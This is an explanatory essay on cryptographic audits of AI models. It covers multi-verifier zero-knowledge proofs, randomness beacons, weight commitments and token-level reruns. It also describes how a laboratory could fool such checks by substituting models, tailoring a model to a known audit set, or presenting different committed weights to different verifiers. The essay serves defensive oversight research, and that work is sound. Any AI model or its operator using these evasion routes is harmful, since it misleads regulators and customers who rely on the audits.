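Let H be 0 and C be 10. If only the auditor learns of the cheating and F is −10, the auditor must catch it more than half the time. If the public learns of it and F is −90, the auditor must catch it more than 10% of the time. This difference matters most for audits that check only a sample of the computation, because they can then make fewer checks. But public exposure deters cheating only if the auditor wants to expose the laboratory. Signatures don't protect against a bribed auditor, who can sign a fabricated transcript together with the laboratory.

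A recording has the same weakness. The court in the cave story had complete videos of both performances but could not tell whether the people in them had agreed on the calls beforehand. A video of the audit could show the laboratory answering every question, which might refute a hostile auditor's claim that it had disconnected, but not that the laboratory hadn't known the challenges in advance. An attested program that generates the challenges and records the messages would help more, but outsiders would then have to trust the hardware.

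A second audit can expose a bribed auditor if the second auditor is honest and draws its own challenges. The second audit must use the same commitment and the same 1,000 requests, because otherwise the laboratory could prove a true statement about a different model or an easier test.

If the two auditors disagree, the public has one auditor's word against the other's. The laboratory can then offer to prove the count to anyone its critics choose. Apart from technical faults, a true count will pass every time, while a false one will pass only if the verifiers are dishonest. These passes are good evidence for someone who trusts at least one of the verifiers, but each remaining sceptic needs another run. Adding verifiers to a single proof also needs care, because corrupt verifiers in existing proofs of this kind may be able to make honest ones reject a true claim, according to an abstract published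 by the IACR (2022), the main association of cryptologists.

### Confidential proof or public evidence

Zero knowledge hides the laboratory's weights whether or not others can check the proof, and non-transferability also stops the verifier from proving the result to anyone else. For example, a laboratory might let a regulator confirm that its unreleased model fails many tests of dangerous behaviour, but not want competitors or journalists to have proof of it. With a deniable proof, the regulator could use what it learned, but a leaked transcript would not prove the result to others. Laboratories might agree to more thorough inspections on these terms.

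Similar reasons arise in business. Liskov and Micali give the example of a university that makes a signed job offer and does not want the candidate to use it to get a better offer elsewhere. Jakobsson and colleagues mention a software company that wants only paying customers to be able to check its signatures.

Coercion is a more serious concern. Jakobsson and colleagues discuss an election in which the voting centre proves to a voter that it counted their vote. If the proof would also convince others, an armed coercer could demand it and learn how the voter had voted. A deniable proof is useless to the coercer because the voter could have forged one for any candidate. Gunn and colleagues note that deniable messaging matters to whistleblowers and dissidents. An employee who secretly proved to a regulator that a laboratory had replaced its audited model might want the same protection.

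But deniability may protect people less in practice than in theory. Leiken and Park point out that courts have always had to deal with evidence that someone could have forged. Courts weigh such evidence together with facts outside the cryptographic model, and Leiken and Park argue that deniability need not change this. A judge who also hears the auditor's testimony and examines bank records and server logs might well conclude that a transcript is genuine. So a deniable proof might not keep a laboratory's embarrassing result out of court, and a regulator might still be able to use it there.

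The public usually has much less evidence than a judge. Asharov and Orlandi describe a related case in which a citizen catches a powerful company cheating but has no evidence to show anyone. If the laboratory harms someone after a private audit, the victim may need to know what the audit found, and an honest auditor may need to defend its report against a laboratory that denies the findings.

Liskov and Micali describe an intermediate arrangement that David Chaum invented for signatures. The recipient cannot use the signature to convince others, but a trusted third party, the designated confirmer, can turn it into an ordinary one that anyone can check. In the job example, the candidate could not prove the offer to a rival university but could still enforce it if the first university denied having made it. A similar arrangement for audits might keep a proof confidential until a court ordered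 its release, although everyone would have to trust the confirmer not to release it earlier.

Without a confirmer or a public proof, the laboratory decides whether there will be evidence that can convince others. It can later publish a flattering result by making a new public proof from the same commitment, and refuse to do so for an embarrassing one. A regulator that may need to show the public a bad result would therefore have to secure the right to a public proof before the inspection begins.

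## Several verifiers and public sources of randomness

A regulator that cannot get a public proof could ask the laboratory to convince several auditors at once, so that bribing one of them is not enough to get a false claim accepted. Suppose the regulator names two auditors, the laboratory names two, and a civil-society group names one. The laboratory could give each of the five a separate designated-verifier proof of its 950 refusals, but that would take five setups and five runs. A multi-verifier proof convinces all five in one run, and it stays sound as long as no more than a stated number of them collude with the laboratory.

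### Splitting every private number five ways

*Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs to Multiple Verifiers* (Yang and Wang, 2022) describes a proof of this kind that tolerates a corrupt minority of verifiers, so at most two in a panel of five. The laboratory uses Shamir secret sharing to split each private number in the computation into five shares. To share x = 5 modulo 101, it picks two random coefficients, say 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial f(z) = 5 + 3z + 2z². The first auditor gets f(1) = 10, and the others get 19, 32, 49 and 70.

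Any three auditors can recover x because three points determine the polynomial. The first three, for example, compute 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5. Two auditors together learn nothing about x, since every value of x fits their two shares equally well.

To add two private numbers, each auditor adds its own shares. For a multiplication, the laboratory also gives the auditors shares of the claimed product, and the auditors check all the products together using random weights, much as in QuickSilver. The weights come from a hash function. The hash has to cover everything the laboratory has sent, but each auditor's shares must stay hidden from the others, so the laboratory also produces a short public message that everyone can hash. The method is secure even if two auditors help the laboratory cheat. The laboratory sends each auditor one message, and the auditors finish the check by exchanging one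 round of short messages.

Any two shares of a number are random values, so the laboratory can send two of the auditors a short seed from which they generate theirs. The other three each need about one field element per multiplication. For a billion multiplications in a 61-bit field, the total is about 23 gigabytes, compared with 38 for five separate QuickSilver runs. In larger panels, the average approaches half an element per auditor for each multiplication. If the number of corrupt auditors stays well below half, the laboratory can pack several numbers into one polynomial, and the amount of data sent to each auditor falls as the panel grows.

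Yang and Wang suggest that Apple could use such a proof to let several agencies audit its system for detecting child sexual abuse material.

The laboratory also has to trust the panel, because the model's weights are among the numbers the laboratory shares out, and any three auditors who pooled their shares could reconstruct the model. The regulator's two auditors and the civil-society auditor could do this without the laboratory noticing. If the laboratory named three auditors instead of two, the other two could not recover the weights, but the laboratory's three could help it prove a false count.

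### How many auditors the laboratory may corrupt

In *Dishonest Majority Multi-Verifier Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Any Constant Fraction of Corrupted Verifiers* (2024), Escudero, Polychroniadou and colleagues allow a majority of the panel to be corrupt, as long as some fixed fraction is honest. Their method builds on VOLE, but the secret key Δ is the sum of five parts, one from each auditor. A laboratory that colludes with three auditors still lacks two parts, so it cannot forge a tag.

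As in other VOLE-based proofs, the laboratory sends only the difference between each private number and a random mask from the preparation phase. The differences need no secrecy, so the laboratory can send them compactly. If two of the five auditors are honest, the laboratory puts two differences on a straight line and sends each auditor one point on it. This takes five field elements for every two numbers, or 2.5 per multiplication for the whole panel. The total is generally proportional to |C|/ε, where |C| is the size of the computation and ε is the honest fraction. With 64 auditors, half of them honest, the total is about two elements per multiplication, compared with about 64 for 64 separate runs. The auditors then exchange two rounds of messages.

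With 64 verifiers, the implementation checks 1.47 million gates (single steps of the computation) per second if it must tolerate 50% corruption, and 0.88 million at 75%. At the higher speed, the laboratory would need about six hours to prove every multiplication individually for one token through a model with 32 billion weights. The shortcut for matrix products would greatly reduce this time, but these protocols need much more engineering before they could handle 1,000 full answers.

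The protocol in *Efficient 1-Round MVZK for Dishonest Majority with Superior Online Overhead* (Duan, Yi and Chen, 2026) tolerates a dishonest prover together with all but one of the verifiers. After a preparation phase, the prover sends a single message. On a small computation of 10,000 AND gates, proving is 9 times faster and checking 47 times faster than in the best previous one-message protocol. Tolerating so many dishonest verifiers can require a lot of communication. Escudero and colleagues note that in an earlier all-but-one protocol, communication grows in proportion to the number of verifiers times the size of the computation.

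An outsider sees only which auditors accepted the proof, not which are corrupt. To be sure that at least one honest auditor accepted, the outsider needs one more acceptance than the number of corrupt auditors the protocol tolerates. The table applies this to the panel of five. Its last two columns give the chance that more auditors are corrupt than the protocol tolerates, first assuming that each auditor is corrupt with probability 10%, independently of the others, and then assuming that the laboratory controls the two it named.

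| Protocol | Corrupt auditors tolerated | Acceptances an outsider needs | Too many corrupt, all independent | Too many corrupt, laboratory controls two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang | 2 | 3 | 0.86% | 27% |
| Escudero and colleagues, two-fifths honest | 3 | 4 | 0.046% | 2.8% |
| Duan and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If the laboratory fills two of five auditor seats and controls both auditors, a protocol that needs an honest majority is less reliable than a single auditor chosen by the regulator who is corrupt with probability 10%. A regulator that wants to use such a protocol should therefore not let the laboratory fill two of the seats.

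The protocols also differ for an outsider who trusts only the civil-society auditor. That auditor's word is enough under Duan and colleagues' protocol but not under Yang and Wang's, where three conspirators among the other four could make the auditor accept a false count. Some systems, such as Prio, which lets a group of servers add up users' private data, are weaker still. Prio is sound only if the prover colludes with none of the servers, although it protects the data as long as one server is honest.

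Drawing the auditors at random from a large pool would make it harder for the laboratory to place its own people. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network in which verifiers rerun a language model on finished answers, at about 1% of the cost of generating them. If 30% of a large pool is corrupt, a random panel of five still has a corrupt majority about 16% of the time, so VeriLLM allows an appeal to a newly drawn panel. According to the paper's analysis of the incentives, one appeal is enough to make honest voting the best strategy, provided that most of the whole pool is honest. The verifiers need the model's weights, so a laboratory with a private model could use only the random draw from this scheme.

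### When corrupt auditors frame an honest laboratory

Corrupt auditors can also work against the laboratory by causing honest ones to reject a true claim. *Your Reputation's Safe with Me* (Hazay, Venkitasubramaniam and Weiss, 2023) calls this framing.

The shares of x = 5 show how this can happen. Suppose the last two auditors report 55 and 82 instead of 49 and 70. These values and the first two auditors' honest shares, 10 and 19, fit the polynomial 7 + 3z². The number now appears to be 7, and the third auditor, who truthfully reported 32, appears to be the liar. An honest auditor can see that the five shares do not all fit one quadratic polynomial but cannot tell which auditors changed theirs.

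In Yang and Wang's protocol, honest auditors stop when this happens. They never accept a false count, but a single hostile auditor can prevent them from accepting a true one. Some honest auditors may accept while others stop, unless the panel adds a step in which each auditor announces whether they are stopping. A newspaper could easily report the interrupted audit as a failed safety test.

Seven auditors would be enough to expose two liars, because the true polynomial would fit at least five shares and a false one at most four (two honest and two invented). *Feta* (Baum, Jadoul and colleagues, 2022) presents two protocols that identify cheaters. If the laboratory's claim is true, the honest verifiers either accept it or all name the same corrupt verifiers, whom they can then exclude. The first protocol requires fewer than a third of the verifiers to be corrupt, and the second fewer than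 a quarter. With a panel of five, both tolerate only one corrupt auditor. Tolerating two would require seven auditors under the first protocol and nine under the second.

The second protocol is fast, taking 96 milliseconds for preparation, 30 for proving and 90 for checking with five verifiers and a computation of a million AND gates. Baum and colleagues describe the verifiers as guarantors for everyone else, so an outsider still has to trust that enough of them are honest.

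Hazay and colleagues give the laboratory a stronger guarantee, which they call strong completeness. Honest verifiers accept a true claim even if a limited number of the others are malicious, so nobody has to exclude a cheater and start again. To achieve this, the prover simulates a joint computation by several imaginary parties and lets the verifiers inspect parts of the simulation. Hazay and colleagues also show how to share a secret once and then prove any number of facts about it, which would suit a laboratory whose model has to pass many tests.

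Five separate designated-verifier proofs avoid much of this trouble. No auditor can interfere with another's check, and even all five together cannot reconstruct the weights. If the public accepts a result when at least s of the five auditors certify it, getting a false result accepted takes s corrupt auditors, and blocking a true one takes 6 − s. With s = 3, the laboratory and its enemies would each have to corrupt three auditors. With s = 5, one hostile auditor could block a true result. For a disputed audit with only a few auditors, separate runs are probably worth the extra work.

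### Challenges from a crowd

A much larger group could supply the random challenges for a single public proof. In *Crowd Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and End-to-end Verifiable Multiparty Computation* (2020), Baldimtsi, Kiayias and colleagues consider people who cannot trust their phones or computers. Each person thinks up a few random bits and contributes them. If each person contributes five, a cheating prover could guess one person's bits about once in 32 attempts, but a hundred honest people contribute 500 bits in total, far too many to guess.

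The bits are hard to combine securely. If the organisers add everyone's contributions modulo 2, corrupt participants can wait until they have seen the honest bits, then choose their own so that the sum gives the laboratory the challenge it prepared for. Having everyone commit to their bits first would make this harder, but people cannot compute commitments in their heads.

Baldimtsi and colleagues instead use a "coalescence function", which turns all the contributions into several blocks of bits. At least one block stays hard to predict whatever the corrupt participants do. The prover posts its first message on a public bulletin board, waits for the participants' bits, and then has to answer a separate challenge from every block, so one unpredictable block is enough to catch a cheating prover. The method needs neither a trusted setup nor the random oracle model.

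However, the method tolerates few corrupt participants. Among n people, the number of corrupt ones can grow only in proportion to nᶜ/log³n, for some constant c below 1. Even with c close to 1, base-2 logarithms and no other constant factor, a million people could include only about 126 corrupt ones. The method grew out of research on elections, where officials check who may vote, but an AI laboratory could easily add a few hundred fake participants to an open online audit.

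### Dating each message before the next beacon value

A randomness beacon supplies challenges without a crowd or a panel. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) credits the original idea to Rabin. *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms* (Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the version for interactive proofs under the name "public registrar model".

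In each round, the laboratory publishes a hash of its message in a public log that records the time. It waits for the next beacon value, derives the challenge from it, and computes its next message. After the last round, it publishes all the messages. Anyone can then check, even years later, that every message matches its hash, that the log recorded each hash before the beacon released the corresponding value, that the laboratory used the right challenges, and that the final equations hold.

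The rules must also specify what each hash may cover. Otherwise, the laboratory could combine a million different messages in a Merkle tree, publish only the root, and reveal whichever message suited it after seeing the challenge. Each entry should therefore be the hash of one complete message. The laboratory should also announce in advance which series of entries belongs to the audit, so that it can't start many proofs at once and show only one that succeeded.

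The interval between beacon values sets a minimum time for the proof. One widely available beacon is drand, which a group of organisations known as the League of Entropy runs together. According to drand (2023), its newer network, quicknet, publishes a value every 3 seconds, and its older one does so every 30 seconds. For a proof with 200 rounds, the waiting time is

200 × 3 seconds = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes.

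The older drand network would need 100 minutes, and the NIST beacon, which publishes one value a minute, would need three hours and 20 minutes. The GKR proof with 3,000 rounds would take 50 hours with the NIST beacon and two and a half hours with quicknet.

These are minimum times. If the laboratory needed 20 seconds to compute each message, it would use only every seventh quicknet value, and 200 rounds would take 70 minutes. But it can prove all 1,000 answers in parallel with the same challenges, so the waiting time does not grow with the size of the test. A proof that needs one outside seed, such as FlashProve-Next in external-seed mode, would wait for only one quicknet value. Outsiders would then not have to trust an auditor to withhold the seed until the laboratory had fixed its answer.

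A beacon works only with a public-coin proof, and an implementation may not be public-coin even when the underlying method is. For example, the implementation that accompanies *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* uses a VOLE-based toolkit and is not publicly verifiable.

### Trust in the beacon's operators

Someone who relies on a beacon proof has to trust the beacon instead of an auditor. If one organisation runs the beacon, that organisation can predict or influence the values, as can anyone who breaks into its machine. A laboratory that knew all 200 challenges in advance could fake the proof, and the public log would look normal.

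Drand divides this power among its members. Each holds a share of a secret signing key, and every beacon value comes from their joint signature. Cloudflare, which helped to set up the network, explains that a group smaller than the threshold can neither predict nor bias a value. In October 2023, the threshold was 12 of 22 nodes, so twelve operators working together could compute every future value.

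They still could not change a value, because the key and the round number determine it, but predicting the value is enough to break a proof. An outsider therefore has to trust that fewer than 12 operators are helping the laboratory and that nobody has broken the elliptic-curve cryptography behind the key.

Drand's *Security Model* describes a subtler attack, in which someone who controls one node knocks enough of the others offline that their own contribution is the last one needed. The attacker then sees the next value before anyone else and can delay its release. A cheating laboratory could use that time to write and log a message that suits the challenge, so outsiders should reject any round in which the value appeared late. Even without an attack, some computers receive a value slightly earlier than others. To allow for this, the rules could require the laboratory to log each message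 a full interval before the value it uses, but 200 rounds would then take 20 minutes instead of 10. If too many nodes go offline, the beacon stops and the laboratory has to wait.

No record proves that a beacon's operators did not compute a value in advance. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) notes that existing beacons generally cannot guarantee fresh values if the whole committee is corrupt, and it proposes a sampling method that uses quantum computers to generate randomness others can certify. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* suggests that a beacon can also mix in outside public information to show that the operator could not have computed some values before a certain date.

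A laboratory can also combine beacons with different operators by adding their bits modulo 2. The result is random if at least one beacon is, as long as no other operator can choose its beacon's bits after seeing the random ones. NIST's design addresses this risk by having each beacon commit to random bits in advance. If the laboratory used both the NIST beacon and drand, a cheater would need help from NIST and from at least 12 drand operators, but each round would take a minute again.

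The laboratory can also hash the beacon value together with all the messages so far and use the result as the challenge. Even if the beacon's operators are corrupt, the proof is then about as hard to forge as a Fiat–Shamir proof, provided its error probability is low enough to allow for private retries.

This fallback does not protect proofs in which the random values affect the result. Bell and colleagues study statistics to which a data holder must add random noise to protect people's privacy. If the data holder could predict the beacon, or computed the randomness alone by hashing, it could keep trying until the noise was as small as it wanted, and every proof it published would still be valid.

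## What the verifier knows of the model: full weights or a commitment

Even when a beacon supplies unpredictable challenges, a GKR proof ends with a claim about the model's weights that the verifier must check. A verifier that holds the weights can do the arithmetic itself, while one that holds only a commitment needs the laboratory's help and learns less about the model.

### Evaluating the weights at a random point

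The final claim concerns a polynomial built from the weights. Suppose a layer has four weights, 3, 7, 2 and 5, attached to the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Exactly one polynomial in two variables takes these values at these points and has degree at most one in each variable. Cryptographers call it the multilinear extension of the table. To find its value anywhere else, the verifier multiplies each weight by a number that depends only on the point and adds up the results. At (4, 6) the multipliers are 15, −18, −20 and 24, which gives

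15 × 3 − 18 × 7 − 20 × 2 + 24 × 5 = −1, or 100 modulo 101.

If the laboratory had run the layer with 8 in place of 7, the value would be 82, and a verifier with the original weights would notice. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a way to prove language model training, two different tables with 2ⁿ entries agree at a random point with probability at most n/|F|. For 32 billion weights, n is 35, so the chance of agreement in the larger field that Sable uses is below one in 10³⁵.

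This takes about two multiplications per weight, roughly the arithmetic a model does for one or two tokens, so a verifier saves a lot of work when the proof covers thousands of tokens. But the verifier has to store the weights, about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the laboratory has to be willing to share them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, note that audits of open models can drop both zero knowledge and the commitment because the weights are already public, which reduces the computation required.

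### Running the model again

A verifier with the weights can also skip the proof and rerun some or all of the test requests. But honest reruns often produce different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most likely token, and produced 80 different texts. Floating-point rounding is a major cause. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the other requests in the batch can even affect which parts are used.

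Their main method, Token-DiFR, compares single tokens instead of whole texts. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which often runs three to five times faster than generating the answer. At each position the model gives a score ℓ to every possible next token. Most serving software adds random noise g, multiplied by a temperature T, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A shared seed fixes the noise, so the verifier can compute the same totals apart from rounding. If the verifier would have picked token v and the provider reported token p, the method measures

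gap = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p]).

Suppose the verifier computes a total for each possible first word of an answer, and the highest is 14.31. The laboratory's answer begins with "Sorry". If the total for "Sorry" is 14.29, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02. If it is 6.31, the gap is 8, and the laboratory probably inserted the word itself.

With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens match exactly. To judge the others, the verifier measures how large the gaps get on trusted machines, sets a threshold, and flags any batch of tokens whose average gap exceeds it. In the experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect a provider that had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler change, storing some of the model's intermediate results at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

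Differences between machines make small changes harder to detect. In one mixture-of-experts model, the average gap revealed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when both sides used the same chips and software, but not when Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two types of Nvidia chip. If both sides use the same chips and software, and the software always adds numbers in the same order, the verifier can simply check that the results are identical.

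Averaging the gaps works best against a provider that cheats throughout. In the refusal test, the laboratory might forge only a short apology at the start of an answer. Ten forged tokens with a gap of 8 would raise the average over 5,000 tokens by 0.016. Karvonen and colleagues found that rare faults are easier to catch if the verifier caps only the most extreme gaps. An auditor who counts refusals should probably also look at the largest gaps in each answer.

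The laboratory must not choose the seed, because it could try seeds until the model happened to refuse. It also has to disclose its sampling code and accept a seed with each request. Sampling at temperature zero has no noise and needs no seed, but a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and run the right model only for them. Without a shared seed, the verifier can still measure how likely the model was to produce the text. For some kinds of change this takes 5 to 10 times as many samples, and a cheating provider can adjust its temperature until the average looks right.

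A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs no shared sampling seed. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the verifier compares it with one it computes itself. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression of the model. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A laboratory could write refusals by hand, run the model over them and send perfect fingerprints, so this method alone can't verify a count of refusals.

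Rerunning the model costs little compared with a cryptographic proof. At a few dollars per million tokens, 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens would cost perhaps $10 to $20. But rerunning requires the weights, so outsiders cannot do it with a closed model. A regulator with confidential access could rerun the refusal test, but the public would have to trust the regulator's report, as with a designated-verifier proof. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the test.

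### Checking the last claim against a commitment

A verifier without the weights asks the laboratory to open its commitment at the random point. As with any challenge, the laboratory must fix the commitment before the point is drawn. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* includes this condition in its security requirement.

In the KZG scheme, an opening can convince a verifier that never sees the weights. Suppose the prover claims that f(4) = 27 for the polynomial f(X) = X² + 2X + 3. A polynomial f takes the value v at r exactly when X − r divides f(X) − v without a remainder. Here f(X) − 27 = (X − 4)(X + 6), so the prover sends a commitment to the quotient, X + 6. The verifier then checks that the two sides of this equation agree at the secret point from the trusted setup. It never learns that point, but a pairing operation lets it compare products of the disguised values. If the prover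 claimed that f(4) = 28, the division would leave a remainder of −1, and there would be no quotient to commit to. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to polynomials in several variables.

The laboratory needs to commit only once per model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves sampled parts of a model's computation, creates the weight commitments when the provider registers the model and reuses them for every request. Solberg does much the same in Sable, where each proof must open the weights but doesn't have to encode them again. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) instead computes a hash of the hidden weights inside the proof and publishes it, so every new proof repeats the hashing.

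Some lighter methods check only parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to the weights and to a record of the values it computed, and the verifier asks to see selected entries. The protocol assumes that the commitment contains the right model. Baser and colleagues' system lets the verifier check selected layers, and for LLaMA2 it adds 0.97% to the provider's running time. With these partial checks, the chance of missing a wrong answer depends on which parts the verifier selects, even though the commitment is practically impossible to cheat.

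### Binding and hiding

Luck and colleagues require two properties of a commitment to a private model. One is binding, which means that nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different models. Without it, the laboratory could show the auditor a cautious model and its customers a different one under the same published commitment.

Whether a commitment is binding can depend on how its parameters were generated. The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* generates its KZG parameters on the local machine. That is enough for measuring speed, but a real service would need parameters from a setup that its verifiers trust.

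Hiding means the commitment reveals nothing about the weights. A plain hash does not achieve this, because anyone with a candidate model can hash it and compare. A journalist could use this test to confirm a suspicion that the laboratory's private model was a copy of an open one, and a thief could use it to show a buyer that stolen weights were genuine. In the definition Luck and colleagues use, the laboratory mixes a random string into the commitment, which prevents such tests.

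Every opening of the commitment at a random point reveals one combination of the weights unless the laboratory masks it. *Seal, Then Sample* adds no masking, so its proofs may leak information about a private model even if the commitment itself hides the weights.

### Different models for different verifiers

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) treats the tags in a VOLE-based proof as a commitment, but only the verifier who holds the matching key can rely on them to bind the prover. Another verifier has a different key and needs new tags, which the prover could attach to different weights.

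In the earlier example, the laboratory holds x = 5 with the tag 12, and an auditor with the global key 37 holds the matching key 29. Suppose the laboratory uses x = 6 with the tag 20 for a second auditor, whose global key is 58 and whose matching key is therefore 76. Both sessions are sound, but the auditors could not discover by comparing their keys that the laboratory used different values of x, because each key is consistent with every possible value.

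A laboratory could therefore give a regulator a proof of 950 refusals by a very cautious model, and give a customer a proof of a high helpfulness score by a more compliant one. Both claims would be true even if no single model had both properties.

To rule this out, the laboratory can publish one commitment and prove in every session that the tagged weights match it. Mystique, by Weng and colleagues, includes a way to convert publicly committed values into privately authenticated ones. The conversion uses a zero-knowledge proof that the prover has opened the public commitment correctly.

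*ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving how a model made of decision trees was trained, describes the goal as a task for an imaginary trusted party. That party checks that the public commitment opens to x, then gives the prover a tag on the same x and the verifier the matching key. A real protocol has to achieve this without the trusted party. *ZKBoost* uses the committed VOLE of Sun and colleagues, who made it more efficient by basing the public commitment and the tags on the same mathematical problem, learning parity with noise. They also apply it to private set intersection, in which a server and a client find the entries that their lists have in common. Each client can then be sure that the server used the same list with every client.

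A verifier can compare tags with a public commitment by testing both at a random point. Suppose the published commitment contains the weights 3, 7, 2 and 5, and the laboratory has tagged four numbers that it claims are the same. The verifier draws the point (4, 6). VOLE lets the two sides add tagged values and multiply them by public constants without communicating, so they can compute a tag and key for the tagged table's value at that point. The laboratory reveals this value and opens the published commitment at the same point. If it tagged the right weights, both values are 100. If it tagged 8 in place of 7, the tagged table's value is 82. A private version would have to mask the value, since it reveals a little about the weights.

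All this assumes that everyone sees the same published commitment. If the laboratory's website showed one commitment to the auditor and another to customers, each proof would pass against the commitment its reader had seen. Publicly verifiable proofs have the same problem. Although anyone can check them, the statement being proved identifies the model only by its commitment. Verifiers therefore need a shared copy of the commitment, for example in a dated public log.

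### From the auditor's certificate to the customer's answer

Luck and colleagues explain how an audit can protect later customers, using the example of an insurance company that approves or denies claims with a private model. The company commits to the model and proves to an auditor that it is accurate enough. The auditor can then sign the commitment. When a customer submits a claim, the company returns its decision with a proof that the committed model produced that decision from the customer's data. The customer checks the auditor's signature, confirms that the proof refers to the signed commitment, and checks the proof.

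For the refusal test, the certificate should name the commitment, the requests, the detector and the required count. It also has to specify the arithmetic. If the audit covered an integer version of the model, the laboratory must serve that version too, unless its proof allows for floating-point rounding, as FlashProve-Next does. Later proofs should also cover any hidden instructions the laboratory places before a customer's prompt, because the same weights may refuse less often under different instructions. Each update to the weights changes the commitment, so the updated model needs a new certificate.

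If the company does not prove that its later answers come from the committed model, the certificate may describe a model that no customer ever uses. The company could commit to a cautious model, pass the audit and serve a different model the next day. The certificate would still be true, and the commitment's binding property would not prevent the switch, because nobody would ask the company to open the commitment.

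The company may not have to prove every answer. Song suggests proving a random 1%, which would quickly expose large-scale substitution. A company that used the wrong model for 1,000 answers would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of escaping detection, or about one in 23,000. With only 50 wrong answers, it would escape about 60% of the time, so sampling gives weak protection to a single customer whom the company has reason to deceive.

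With random checks, the provider should also sign each answer before it learns which ones it must prove. Otherwise, it could deny having given the bad ones. Failure to deliver a requested proof should count against the provider, since a dishonest one would claim a technical fault rather than admit that it cannot prove the answer.

### What the commitment leaves unproved

Even if the laboratory proves every answer, customers learn only that it used the weights it committed to. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) call this guarantee "commitment-relative" in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, meaning that it ties each answer to the committed weights but not to any outside reference model. Baser and colleagues likewise note that checking a commitment does not establish provenance.

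For an open model, anyone can check the commitment by recomputing it from the published weights. For a private model, someone has to inspect the weights in confidence. The registrar in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* checks their declared structure and the size of the numbers. It could also compare the weights with a reference copy, but everyone else would have to trust its report.

A commitment also does not show that the weights belong to a capable model. Gong and colleagues found that a provider can commit to weights that fit a large declared model and yield valid proofs, while doing only the work of a much smaller model to produce the answers. Auditors can make this riskier for the provider by asking difficult questions it has not seen before, paraphrasing prompts, and switching off parts of the network during tests. A provider could also prove facts about the structure of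 its weights, such as that certain matrices are not entirely zero, but these proofs add a lot of work and do not rule out every form of the problem. Trusted hardware could attest to the computation, but it may have its own security flaws.

How much a provider would gain is less clear. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 IEEE security conference pointed out that many users judge a model by its answers, not by its size. A large exaggeration might therefore show in the quality of the answers, and a small one might save little money. The finding matters less for the refusal test, because the count measures behaviour whatever the model's size. It would matter more if a law or a price depended on the number of weights.

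A commitment to the model also does not show how the laboratory trained it. To prove that, the laboratory has to commit to the training data as well. In Luck and colleagues' general scheme, the statement can contain one commitment to the model and another to the training data, including any random choices made during training. The proof then shows that both, together with the test data, satisfy the auditor's condition. *ZKBoost* offers such proofs for decision trees, and *zkLLMPoT* for language models. These proofs can rule out a false account of the training, but a laboratory that knew the test in advance could still train a model exactly as it claims, on data that make the test result misleading.

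## Who chooses the test data and the training seeds, and when

A laboratory can tailor its model to a test only if it learns the questions before it commits to the weights. The random challenges in the earlier sections don't prevent this, because they check only that the laboratory did its arithmetic correctly. An audit also needs separate randomness to choose the test requests, and the laboratory must not learn that choice before it commits to the weights.

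### True proofs of a misleading result

Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests in the refusal test come from a public benchmark. The laboratory could train a model to refuse only the exact wording of those requests, then commit to the weights and prove 1,000 refusals. The proof would be sound and the count correct, but a customer who rephrased a request would get an answer.

Luck and colleagues study companies that cheat in this way. In their threat model, the company may choose any weights and any training data, and the auditor can inspect neither. The auditor follows the protocol but may try to learn the company's secrets. In ordinary data poisoning, by contrast, an outsider secretly adds bad examples to the training data of a company that wants a good model.

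Most of the experiments used decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple checks. A company that knew the audit set in advance could get a model certified at over 99% accuracy even though it scored under 30% on fresh data from the same source. It could also make a model look almost perfectly fair to men and women in the audit when it was almost completely unfair elsewhere. The gap was smaller in a preliminary test with neural networks, where average accuracy was 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on other data. Some of these attacks worked even when the company knew only part of the audit set.

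A proof of training would not expose the cheating. Comparing the training data with the audit data does not help much either. Luck and colleagues show that a company can make the two look alike on common statistical tests.

They also examined nine published systems for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six let the company supply the data used for the certificate. The papers describing the other three suggest using public datasets and don't make clear when the company sees the audit set. Of the three systems that resist the attack, two check the model on customers' own queries. The third, from *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, makes the company commit to its model before the client reveals the test set. Both sides also deposit money, and the company loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy.

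Luck and colleagues stress that they did not break the cryptography of the six systems. The systems prove true statements about one dataset, and the mistake is to read those statements as describing how the model behaves in general.

### A definition that covers fresh data

Their own security definition separates the property an auditor cares about, such as the error rate on all data of some kind, from the test the auditor can run on a limited sample. Of its four requirements, completeness means that a company whose model has the property passes the test, except with a small stated probability. Binding covers the training data as well as the model, and zero knowledge has its usual meaning.

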